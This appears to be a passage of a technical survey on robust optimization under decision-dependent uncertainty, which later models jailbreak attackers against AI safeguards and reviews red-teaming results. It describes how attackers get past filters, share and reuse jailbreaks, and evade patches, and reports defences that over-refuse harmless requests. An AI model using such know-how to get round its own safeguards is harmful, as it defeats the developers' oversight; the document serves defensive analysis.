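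When a set does not allow interdiction cuts, the solver uses intersection cuts. It surrounds a failed solution with a region known to contain no acceptable decision, follows the edges leading away from the solution until they leave the region, and cuts off everything before those exit points. These cuts are valid only in the current branch of the search, whereas interdiction cuts are valid everywhere.

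The tests used knapsack problems with 20 to 100 items and 1 to 1,000 constraints on the attacker. When the defender could remove individual threats, interdiction cuts solved 97 of 100 instances in two hours, intersection cuts solved 52, MibS 43, and Yasol 41. MibS might have done better if it had detected that the defender was removing threats, since it has special techniques for that case.

When the decision changed the attacker's total instead, the new method solved 62 instances without any special cuts and 58 with intersection cuts, so computing those cuts was not worth the time. MibS solved 45 and Yasol solved 41. Extra constraints on the attacker mostly made the problems easier. Without special cuts, the new method solved 8 of 25 instances with one constraint and 20 of 25 with 100, probably because a more restricted attacker has fewer combinations to try.

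Lefebvre and colleagues also rewrote 223 problems from a public bilevel library as robust problems. The new method solved 129 of them with intersection cuts, and its bilevel counterpart solved 119. Interdiction cuts are the best-supported choice for a defender who can switch off individual threats completely, although the evidence comes from only one family of problems.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram makes duality usable again by representing the attacker's combinations of channels as routes through a network. At each step, the attacker either uses or skips one channel. Partial plans that leave the same options open lead to the same point, so the network can be much smaller than the list of combinations.

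In the example, let $v_0$ be the most damage the attacker can do from the start. Let $v_1$ be the most it can still do after using A, $v_2$ the most after skipping A, and $v_3$ the most it can do when only C is left to consider. The attacker cannot afford B after A, so the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_0 &\ge 10(1-x_A) + v_1, & v_0 &\ge v_2, & v_1 &\ge v_3,\\
v_2 &\ge 8(1-x_B) + v_3, & v_2 &\ge v_3, & v_3 &\ge 3(1-x_C), \quad v_3 \ge 0 .
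\end{aligned}
$$

The defender minimizes $v_0$. With C removed, $v_3 = 0$, $v_2 = 8$ and $v_0 = 10$, which is the true damage. These inequalities are the dual of a longest-route problem. They are exact because splitting effort between routes never beats taking the longest one.

Lozano and Borrero built a model of this kind with a separate flow for each robust constraint. The model outperformed their column-and-constraint method when there was only one robust constraint. *Constrained Shortest-Path Reformulations via Decision Diagrams for Structured Two-stage Optimization Problems* (2022) had used similar diagrams for robust problems with discrete decisions and fixed uncertainty sets.

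If every combination of attacks leaves a different amount of effort, the diagram for thirty attacks could need about a billion points. If every attack's effort is a multiple of 1% of the total, each stage needs at most 101 points and the whole diagram needs about 3,000. Rounding efforts down this way is safe because it can only make the attacker stronger. *Network Flow Models for Robust Binary Optimization with Selective Adaptability* (2024) also uses approximate diagrams to compute bounds when the exact ones are too large.

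### Acting after the attack

So far the defender has made all its decisions before the attack. Often it can also act afterwards, for example by blocking an account or repairing a link. Such a later decision $y$ is called recourse, and it adds a third step to the problem:

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{u \in U(x)}\ \min_{y \in Y(x,u)}\ \ell(x,u,y).$$

In the original example, the attacker can divide its effort, and hardening a channel lowers its cap to 0.2. Suppose the defender can also cancel up to 0.4 units of attack.

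| Hardened channel | No cancellation | Cancellation placed in advance | Cancellation after seeing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.11 | 6 |
| A | 8.4 | 5.12 | 4.8 |

If the defender has to place the cancellation in advance, it must divide the 0.4 between A and B, but if it can wait, it puts all of it where the attack falls. Being able to respond after the attack also makes hardening A less valuable, because hardening then reduces the damage by only 1.2, compared with 1.6 without cancellation. If hardening A costs 1.5, a defender who ignored its own later response would buy it even though it is worth only 1.2.

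Column-and-constraint generation adds a new copy of the response variables (the "columns") to the main problem for every listed attack. Flambard (2025), in *An SICG algorithm*, compares this with adding a single constraint per round and no new variables. The extra variables make the main problem larger but give a better guarantee on the number of rounds.

The standard version fails when the uncertainty set depends on the decision. With nothing hardened, the worst attack puts 1 unit on A and does damage of 6 after the response. If the method stores this attack unchanged, it assigns damage of 6 to every decision, including hardening A, which makes the attack impossible. Both bounds are then 6, so the method stops and returns 6 as the optimum, as if hardening had no benefit, when the true optimum is 4.8.

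Bo Zeng and Wei Wang's *Two-stage robust optimization with decision dependent uncertainty* (2022) avoids this error by storing the attacker's priorities instead of the attack. The main problem contains the conditions for an attack to be optimal under those priorities, so it recalculates the attack for each decision. Here the priorities amount to putting as much as possible into A and the rest into B. With A hardened, the attack becomes 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, which gives the correct damage of 4.8. *Robust Distribution Network Reconfiguration Using Mapping-based Column-and-Constraint Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to electricity networks, using a rule that maps each decision to a corner of the uncertainty set for that decision.

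The adversarial problem is much harder when the defender's responses include yes-or-no decisions, because no dual can replace the defender's last move. Wang and Zeng (2023) give exact and approximate algorithms for problems in which both the uncertainty set and the responses may be partly discrete. They note that there is very little earlier work on such algorithms.

A simpler approximation is a decision rule, where the defender commits in advance to a formula for its response, such as "cancel 40% of the attack on every channel". The problem then has only two steps and can be solved using duality. In the example, this rule gives damage of 6 with nothing hardened, the same as a free response, and 5.04 with A hardened, slightly worse than the 4.8 from a free response. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* uses more flexible, nonlinear rules, which also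 cover whole-number responses and later decisions that change the uncertainty set.

The defender can also prepare a fixed number $K$ of response plans and choose among them after the attack, a method called $K$-adaptability. With nothing hardened, the two plans "cancel 0.4 on A" and "cancel 0.4 on B" are enough to reach 6, while the best single plan gives 7.11. The software package *ROC++* (2020) offers both piecewise constant rules and prepared plans. It accepts decision-dependent sets if only yes-or-no decisions made at the start affect them.

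### Paying for information before acting

A defender may also have to spend resources to learn where the attacker has directed its effort. Suppose a shipment can take any of three routes, each normally taking 20 hours, and an attacker can add up to 10 hours of delay in total, split among the routes in any way. If the defender picks a route without inspecting any, the attacker delays that route by the full 10 hours and the trip takes 30. If the defender inspects one route first, the attacker's best plan is to delay that route by 5 hours and keep the other 5 for whichever uninspected route the defender might pick, so the trip takes 25 hours. Inspecting two routes reduces the trip to 23.3 hours, and inspecting the third brings no further gain.

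Chen and colleagues give a formula for problems like this one, in which the decision-maker picks a single item. Let $c_i$ be the normal cost of item $i$, $d_i$ its largest possible increase and $Q$ the group of inspected items. If the largest possible increase on any one item uses one unit of the adversary's budget, raising the cost of item $i$ to at least $z$ uses

$$r_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ z-c_i\}}{d_i}$$

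units. To make every choice cost at least $z$, the adversary needs a total budget of

$$\sum_{i \in Q} r_i \ +\ \max_{j \notin Q}\, r_j .$$

The adversary must spend budget on every inspected item because those increases must be in place before the decision-maker chooses. For the uninspected items, it needs only enough budget for the one that requires the most, since it can wait to see which item the decision-maker picks. Inspection therefore helps by making the adversary commit part of its budget early. The model assumes that the adversary cannot change an item after it is inspected, so an attacker who can move after an inspection would remove much of this benefit.

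When the decision-maker picks one item, each inspected item contributes a separate term to a sum, so the best items to inspect are easy to find. Having to pick even two items removes this separation and makes the problem harder than ordinary robust optimization. Chen and colleagues (November 2026) prove this by using the two-item case to encode another hard problem, splitting a list of numbers into two groups of equal size and equal sum. They also show that the general problem is in NP if linear constraints define the possible inspections and choices.

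Mixed-integer solvers can handle some of these problems exactly. Omer, Poss and Rougier give a mixed-integer linear formulation for cases where the final choice has a compact linear description. *Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems* uses column-and-constraint generation with the roles reversed, building a list of the decision-maker's possible choices instead of the adversary's attacks. Vayanos and colleagues rely on prepared plans. They use a related method to choose which questions to ask about people's preferences before recommending a policy for allocating donated kidneys.

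### From easy problems to undecidable ones

In August 2026, Poss and colleagues published a systematic classification of these problems by difficulty. Problems in P can be solved by fast general methods. For problems in coNP, the mirror image of NP, a computer can quickly check a proof that no solution exists. At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even checking a proposed defence can require solving the hard problem of whether some attack defeats it. The third level adds a hard choice of response to each attack. The table assumes linear constraints and, except in its last row, limits on the size of every variable.

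| Model | Difficulty | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous decisions, fixed continuous set | P | None, since duality gives a linear program |
| Whole-number decisions, continuous set (fixed or decision-dependent) | NP-complete | There are many combinations of decisions, but a linear program checks each one |
| Continuous decisions, fixed discrete set | coNP-complete | Finding the worst attack is hard |
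| Continuous decisions, fixed set, continuous recourse | coNP-complete | The attacker has to anticipate the response |
| Whole-number decisions, discrete set (fixed or decision-dependent) | Complete for the second level | Both the defender and the attacker face hard choices |
| Continuous decisions, decision-dependent continuous set | As hard as solving polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers | Duality multiplies continuous decisions by continuous multipliers |
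| Whole-number decisions and recourse, any of these sets | Complete for the third level | The response is a hard choice as well |
| Whole-number decisions without upper limits, decision-dependent set | Undecidable | The model can encode quadratic equations in unlimited whole numbers |

The order is only approximate, because nobody knows exactly how the row on polynomial equations compares with the levels of the hierarchy. A problem in that row is nevertheless in NP if it has only one uncertain constraint and the decision changes only the right-hand sides of the attacker's limits. The original three-channel example meets both conditions, as do many models in which protection lowers caps.

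A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Every undecidable case in the classification combines a decision-dependent set with whole-number decisions or responses of unlimited size, so a modeller can avoid undecidability by putting an upper limit on every variable. A defender choosing which measures to switch on already has such limits, but making the attacks discrete still moves that defender's problem into a harder class.

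When decisions and responses are integers, the problem with full recourse is at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the defender instead prepares a fixed number of plans, the problem drops to the second level when attacks are discrete and to NP when they are continuous. A defender who can prepare only a few responses in practice should therefore model only those, because modeling full recourse would make the problem harder and assume flexibility that the defender does not have.

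## Building a decision-dependent model of jailbreak attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as help with a serious crime. The developer chooses the safeguards first and attackers respond to them, so the problem has the same leader-and-follower structure as the earlier models. The hard part is deciding which attacks belong in the uncertainty set.

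If the attacker is modelled as a list of known attacks, a defence can beat the whole list and still be weak. *CoDeL* (2026) studies a related threat, in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent will read. When the defender trained against a fixed suite of attacks, their success rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds, and the defender learned little from later rounds. The success rate rose from 27% to 66% when the attacker kept learning against a fixed defender. Defences against jailbreaks have also failed quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers publicly broke one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release.

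If the uncertainty set instead contains every input that could ever succeed, the worst case is about equally bad under every defence, and no safeguard seems worthwhile. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) cites a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. But safeguards can still make a successful attack take longer to find, and a useful model has to account for that delay.

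### The effort-budget model

Let $x$ be the choice of safeguards, $c(a,x)$ the effort that attack $a$ needs against them, $h(a)$ the harm it does and $o(x)$ the overhead of the safeguards. An attacker with budget $B$ can carry out any attack in

$$U(x) = \{\,a \in A : c(a,x) \le B\,\},$$

and the defender solves

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \Big\{\, o(x) + \max_{a \in U(x)} h(a) \Big\}.$$

Effort can be measured in hours, money or queries, as long as $B$ uses the same unit. Effort includes the time needed to find the attack, so $A$ can contain attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the modeller can estimate how long inventing them would take. In practice the modeller would group attacks into types and use the effort of the easiest attack in each type. $A$ should also contain "no attack", with zero effort and zero harm, so that $U(x)$ is never empty. The model assumes attackers know which safeguards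 are in place, or can find out by trying.

Overhead covers computation and wrongful refusals, which can be frequent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rival defence that stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding requests that a Llama model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 from 41% to under 1%, but wrongful refusals rose from 32.5% to 55%.

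No published paper appears to apply decision-dependent uncertainty sets to jailbreaks, so this model combines known parts. The budget comes from budgeted uncertainty sets, and the attacker's response to the leader's choice comes from Stackelberg games. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) is closely related. It optimizes a defence against the worst attack available to an assumed adversary, and its analysis of unknown adversaries uses the probability that the real adversary is stronger than the assumed one. That possibility is also the main concern in choosing $B$.

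In most of the earlier sets, protection lowered a cap. Here it raises the price of an attack, which the moving-limits form could not express. With many yes-or-no safeguards, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program if safeguard $i$ multiplies the effort of attack $a$ by a fixed factor $e^{s_{ai}}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\,z,\,t}\quad & \sum_i o_i x_i + t \\
\text{s.t.}\quad & t \ge h_a z_a, \qquad \log c_a + \sum_i s_{ai} x_i + M z_a \ \ge\ \log B + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } a,
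\end{aligned}
$$

where $c_a$ is the effort with no safeguards, $x_i$ and $z_a$ are 0 or 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive margin. The model can set $z_a$ to 0, and so ignore the harm from attack $a$, only if the safeguards push its effort above the budget. The fixed factors are a strong assumption. If two filters have the same blind spot, an attack that gets past one gets past both, and the second filter adds almost no effort.

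### An invented example with two filters

The following numbers are invented. There are three types of attack, and the defender can use no filter, one or two.

| Attack type | Harm | Hours with no filter | Hours with one filter | Hours with two filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 40 | 200 |
| Q | 6 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The overhead is 0 with no filter, 1 with one and 3 with two. Adding the worst affordable harm gives these totals:

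| Attacker's budget in hours | No filter | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 300 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

With 50 hours, an attacker facing two filters has time only for R, so the total is 2 + 3 = 5. With 100 hours, it also has time for Q, which raises the total to 9, still better than the 10 with no filters. With 300 hours, it has time for all three, so the filters only add overhead and the best choice is to use none.

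A single filter is the best choice only for budgets from 2 hours up to 5. At 50 hours, it is worse than no filter because P still fits within the budget, even though the filter makes P forty times as hard.

### Why the best defence changes suddenly

Two filters are best for any budget from 5 hours up to 200, and at 200 hours the best choice jumps to none. A defender who thinks the budget is 190 hours when it is 210 installs both filters and ends up with a total of 13 instead of 10.

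Filters still stop weaker attackers, but the worst-case model ignores this benefit because it considers only the strongest attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker has 300 hours with probability $p$ and 50 hours otherwise. The expected total with two filters is $5 + 8p$, so the filters are worth having if $p$ is below 62.5%.

This reply is weaker when there are many attackers and one success does all the harm. If each attacker independently has a 1% chance of having 300 hours, the chance that at least one does exceeds 62.5% once there are 98 attackers. A public AI service has far more users than that, though most are not attackers.

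Part of the jump comes from treating effort as an exact number. Suppose instead that the hours in the table are averages and that an attacker has the same chance of finding an attack in every hour. An attacker who spends $B$ hours on an attack with average effort $c$ then succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-B/c}$. Against two filters, an attacker who spends 50 hours on P succeeds 22% of the time. The best choice still switches from two filters to none, now at a budget of about 241 hours, but the two options have equal totals there. Misjudging the budget by 20 hours near that point makes the total about 0.3 worse, instead of 3.

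The value of filters also depends on whether harm adds up across successes. If it does, a 300-hour attacker facing no filters can carry out P 300 times and do 3,000 units of harm. With one or two filters, R becomes the most harmful use of the time, and the total falls to 600 units with one filter and 300 with two. Filters are then well worth their overhead at any budget. This version probably fits fraud or harassment better, while the original model fits dangerous knowledge that an attacker needs to obtain only once.

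### Attackers who share what they find

The budget $B$ describes an attacker who works alone. Attackers who share successes in effect pool their budgets. Four people with 50 hours each have 200 hours together, enough to find P against two filters. A defender who planned for one attacker expects a total of 5 and gets 13. In the version of the model with luck, four independent searches raise the chance that someone finds P from 22% to 63%.

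Sharing also makes attacks faster to repeat. Suppose the harm from each use adds up and anyone can reuse a known attack in an hour. Against two filters, a group with 300 hours can spend 60 finding Q and the other 240 reusing it, causing 1,446 units of harm in total. Without reuse, the total was 300. Reuse therefore reduces the share of the 3,000 units of harm that the filters prevent from nine tenths to about half.

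Attackers share jailbreak prompts, and Zhou and colleagues took 155 of them from public collections for their experiments. Attacks can also carry over between AI models, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* when they tested trained attackers on models not used in training. An attacker may therefore develop most of an attack on a model it runs itself, where the defender can't see the attempts or suspend the account. $c(a,x)$ should still include this unobserved effort.

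A shared tool has the same effect as a larger budget, because $U(x)$ depends only on the ratio of effort to budget. If a tool cuts the effort of every attack to a sixth, an attacker with 50 hours can do what previously took 300 hours.

### Filters as targets, and patching after an attack

In the example, adding a filter never makes an attack easier. Real filters may create new attacks, since someone can try to make a filter block legitimate users. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model that is rewarded for this as well as for obtaining harmful answers. That shows it is reasonable to plan for attackers with this aim, but not how common they are.

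Suppose using two filters makes a new attack S possible, which takes 10 hours and causes wrongful refusals with harm $s$. At a budget of 50 hours, the total with two filters becomes $3 + \max\{2, s\}$. The filters are still worth having if $s$ is below 7.

Patching is a form of recourse because the defender acts after the attack. To test how well a defender can patch from very few examples, Peng and colleagues took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 similar attempts for each kind, and retrained an input filter on them. Averaged over three AI models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15-fold for variants left out of the filter's training. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The variants were fixed in advance, so the test does not measure how much effort an attacker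 would need to get round the patch.

The value of patching an attack depends on how much harm it does before the patch. Suppose the defender patches an attack after a fraction $f$ of its harm has occurred. At 50 hours, the total is $10f$ with no filter and $3 + 2f$ with two, so the filters are worth having only if $f$ is above 37.5%. At 100 hours, the threshold is 75%. Fast patching can therefore replace filters when harm builds up over weeks of use. It doesn't help against an attack that obtains dangerous information in a single answer, where $f = 1$.

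Peng and colleagues also assume that the defender can recognize successful jailbreaks afterwards. Attackers who share jailbreaks may make this easier, because an attack that thousands of people use is easier to notice than one that a single person keeps secret. A patch also makes everything the group put into finding that attack worthless.

Repeated patching could in principle close every hole. Majumdar and Chavan consider $N$ possible attacks, each of which the defender has at least a probability $q$ of finding in any round while it remains open. If every repair works and no update undoes an earlier one, the probability that any attack is still open after $t$ rounds is at most

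$$N(1-q)^t .$$

If testers have a 1% chance of finding each of 1,000 attacks in every round, 991 rounds are enough to close them all with 95% confidence. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks make this much faster. If testers instead try one random attack per round, closing all 1,000 one at a time takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks form 20 equal families and one repair closes a family, it takes about 72 rounds.

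These conditions are hard to meet. Later training can weaken earlier protection, so Majumdar and Chavan recommend retesting every past repair after each update and checking that the system doesn't block harmless requests. The set of possible attacks may also keep growing, for example as models accept longer inputs. The defender can then block each attack eventually but still have at least one unblocked at any moment, which is all an attacker needs.

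### Stackelberg models of jailbreak defence

The effort-budget model gives the attacker a fixed number of hours and does not ask whether the attack is worth them. Majumdar and Chavan instead let the attacker decide how hard to search. The defender first buys a rate $m$ of finding weaknesses before attackers do and a rate $\mu$ of repairing them after a successful attack. The attacker then chooses its effort $a$, which finds a weakness at rate $ra$. A successful attack earns it $v$ per unit of time until the repair, and each unit of effort costs $k$, so its expected gain is

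$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - k a .$$

The first fraction is the value of a success, since a repair takes $1/\mu$ on average, and the second is the probability of finding the weakness before the defender does. The first bit of effort earns $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, and further effort earns less. The attacker therefore gives up exactly when

$$m\mu \ \ge\ \theta = \frac{vr}{k}.$$

Doubling the speed of repair deters the attacker as much as doubling the speed of discovery. If the product $m\mu$ is less than $\theta$, the attacker succeeds with probability $1 - \sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$.

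Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. In one of the paper's examples, with illustrative numbers, the discovery rate $m$ and the repair rate $\mu$ both start at 1, $\theta$ is 4, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while an attack works. With no investment, the attacker succeeds half the time and the expected loss is 4. If each extra unit of discovery costs 1.5 and each extra unit of repair costs 2, the best plan raises $m$ to 1.09 and $\mu$ to 1.63. The attacker still succeeds a third of the time, but investment and losses total about 3.03, compared with 3.43 for full deterrence.

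When attacks become very cheap, the best response is to spend on repair. In another of their examples, where defences are cheaper and attack effort is an eighth of its original price, the best plan buys no extra discovery and raises the repair rate to 2.40. The total is 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery. This corrects the 300-hour row of the filter example. A defender whose filters can't keep out the strongest attacker should consider faster patching before concluding that nothing is worth buying.

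In this model, the amount of attack activity is also an unreliable measure of how well a defence works. When discovery improves, an attacker who still finds the search worthwhile may search harder to stay ahead, even though their chance of success falls.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a single conversation as a turn-by-turn game. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects each prompt, and the attacker sees the response before choosing its next one. Han and Zhu assume that both sides know the full history and that the attacker always plays its best response. The full game is far too large to solve, so their defence simulates what the attacker might try next and blocks prompts that closely resemble a past or simulated success.

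They gave a search-based attacker a budget of queries against the model DeepSeek-V3 and averaged five runs:

| Queries | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The defence removes a smaller share of successes as the budget grows, which is what we would expect from the effort-budget model. It also worked less well on some other language models. On Llama-3.1-70B, 100 queries produced 27.2 successes with the defence and 33.8 without.

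The defender in this game loses 1 for a jailbreak and nothing for a blocked prompt, so refusing everything is an optimal strategy. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that their defence is precise, but the game has no penalty for blocking that would keep it precise. Their test of stability also favours the defender, because it uses the average success rate of nearby prompts rather than that of the most successful one. If 1% of nearby prompts succeed, an attacker who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works.

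### Training attackers and defenders together

Joint training replaces the list of attacks with a second player that learns to attack while the defender learns to resist. Liu and colleagues have one AI model play both roles in a zero-sum game. They prove that if play reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. This holds because refusing always earns the defender at least zero, so at equilibrium no prompt from the attacker can push the defender's reward below zero.

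This guarantee applies only at the equilibrium, which training may never reach, and "safely" means only that the model scoring the answers classifies them as safe. The practical results are good, but the trained model is still far from completely safe. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks on a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training against fixed attacks, and 37% after joint training.

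Paulus and colleagues use separate models and give the attacker aims of its own. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They avoid giving the two models strictly opposed interests because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. The same choice separates robust programs, where the attacker is malicious, from bilevel programs, where it has its own objective.

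They compared their method with Liu and colleagues' method on two small models. The adaptive column gives the highest success rate among four attack methods that can respond to the defended model.

| Model and training | Success of fixed attacks | Best adaptive attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, Liu and colleagues | 16.8% | 40.9% | 98.4% |
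| Qwen, Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 49.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama, Liu and colleagues | 14.9% | 34.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama, Paulus and colleagues | 7.4% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

The fixed attacks understate the risk in every row, and by the largest factor for the best-defended models. For the models that Paulus and colleagues trained, the most successful adaptive attack needs access to the model's internal workings, and none of the others succeeded more than 13% of the time. The Llama results also show that making a model safer can make it less useful, since both methods left it refusing more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

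Letting the attacker learn during training clearly lowered attack success on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the other. Paulus and colleagues found success rates of 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% when they kept the attacker fixed, and 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% when they let it learn.

A learning attacker can also become repetitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues updated the attacker and defender in turns and found that a stronger attacker produces a more robust defender. But their attacker came to use a narrow range of approaches, which they think may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs. By the end, attacks on the same request were 37% to 39% less varied than at the start, while first-try success had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The experiment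 had no comparison group with a fixed defender, so it cannot show whether joint training caused the narrowing.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their attacker's prompts stayed varied when the defender learned too, and became repetitive when the defender was fixed. The training methods may explain the difference, since their attacker reasons privately before writing each prompt, and a version without that reasoning produced the least varied attacks. Either way, a trained attacker samples only part of $U(x)$, and the defender may learn to resist only that part. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that an attacker that kept evolving beat the released defenders from two other joint-training projects more than 92% of the time.

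Joint training aims to produce a defender that does well against the attacker it trained with. But a developer commits to a model by releasing it, and attackers then have months to respond. The success rates in these studies come from a set number of tries, whereas the effort-budget model requires data on how many more tries, or hours, an attacker needs for each additional safeguard.

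## Estimating how attackers respond and testing the model

In the filter example, a defender who expects an attacker with 100 hours installs both filters, for a total of 9. That choice relies on the estimate that attack P takes 200 hours against two filters. If P really takes 90 hours, the attacker has time for it and the total is 13, so the defender would have done better with no filter, for a total of 10. The estimate only has to be right about whether P takes more than 100 hours, because any true figure above 100 gives a total of 9 and any lower one gives 13.

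The effort-budget model requires estimates of how much effort each type of attack takes under each defence, which types exist, and what attackers want. All three can change when the defence changes.

### Why records of past attacks are not enough

Past attacks were aimed at the defences in place at the time. With no filter, P, Q and R each take an hour, so a log from that period contains only one-hour attacks. We cannot tell from it whether a filter would multiply P's effort by 2 or by 200. The log may not even contain the method that will be easiest once a filter is in place, because nobody needed that method before. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get round defences that used to work.

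Logs of successful attacks also leave out the people who gave up. Suppose ten people attack a filter. One succeeds after 20 hours, and the other nine give up after 50 hours each. The log shows one success that took 20 hours, but the group spent 470 hours in total. If every hour has the same chance of success, 470 hours is the better estimate of the average effort needed to succeed.

Attackers' aims are harder to estimate than their effort. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as expecting that people who could profit from cyberattacks will try to bypass its safeguards. That is a sensible guess about who will attack, but a defender cannot use it to predict what they will do when their preferred target is closed. Paid testers cannot settle this either, because they pursue whatever the bounty rewards.

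### What the testers' hours show

The largest published measurements come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most count universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a set of filters trained on examples generated from written rules. The reward was up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

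If every hour had the same chance of success, we could conclude from this result with 95% confidence that a success takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. But the 4,720 hours averaged less than 12 per invited person. A hundred people who each spend 12 hours may learn much less about a filter than one person who spends 1,200, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps going for months. The filters were also an early version that refused many more harmless requests than later ones.

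Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests of an improved version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% without the filters. The refusal rate doesn't measure $c(a,x)$, because a blocked attempt might succeed after five more minutes of work or five hundred more hours.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems in a similar way, using eight target questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

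| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Reported hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 on average for four universal jailbreaks |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 for one universal jailbreak |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 on average for high-risk attacks |
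| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 for the one high-risk attack |

The production system has the lowest rate, but a single find is weak evidence. If it were no better than the system in the top row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different AI models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

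The estimate for the production system also depends heavily on whose effort the modeller counts. The tester who found its one high-risk attack spent 30 hours, while all the testers together spent about 1,736. If the finder was lucky, 1,736 hours is a reasonable estimate of the average effort needed, and an attacker with 100 hours would succeed about 6% of the time. If the finder was unusually skilled, an equally skilled attacker would need only about 30 hours and would nearly always succeed with 100. A worst-case model should use the smaller figure unless there is evidence that the finder was lucky.

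Even the most skilled bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore can't establish a lower limit on the effort experts need to find one.

Overhead is much easier to measure because ordinary use supplies plenty of data. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production filters in the background for a month and found that the filters would have refused 0.05% of requests. The production filters used 3.5% as much computation as the separate filters.

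The defender also needs to measure the harm $h(a)$, because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less, so a defender should not rely on this loss of quality.

### Expert time and the price of a jailbreak

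The UK government's AI Security Institute reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the measure required for the effort-budget model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading models released six months apart. In tests for biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and over 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

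Those two times measure different things, because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness and the 7-hour attack required a new method. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker might also need only minutes. A modeller should therefore record the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks makes this distinction by scoring both how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

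The scale also scores how much the attacker gains compared with existing tools, so the same jailbreak can become less harmful over time. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be severe if no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of harmful content. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for the model, such as an average, would hide this difference.

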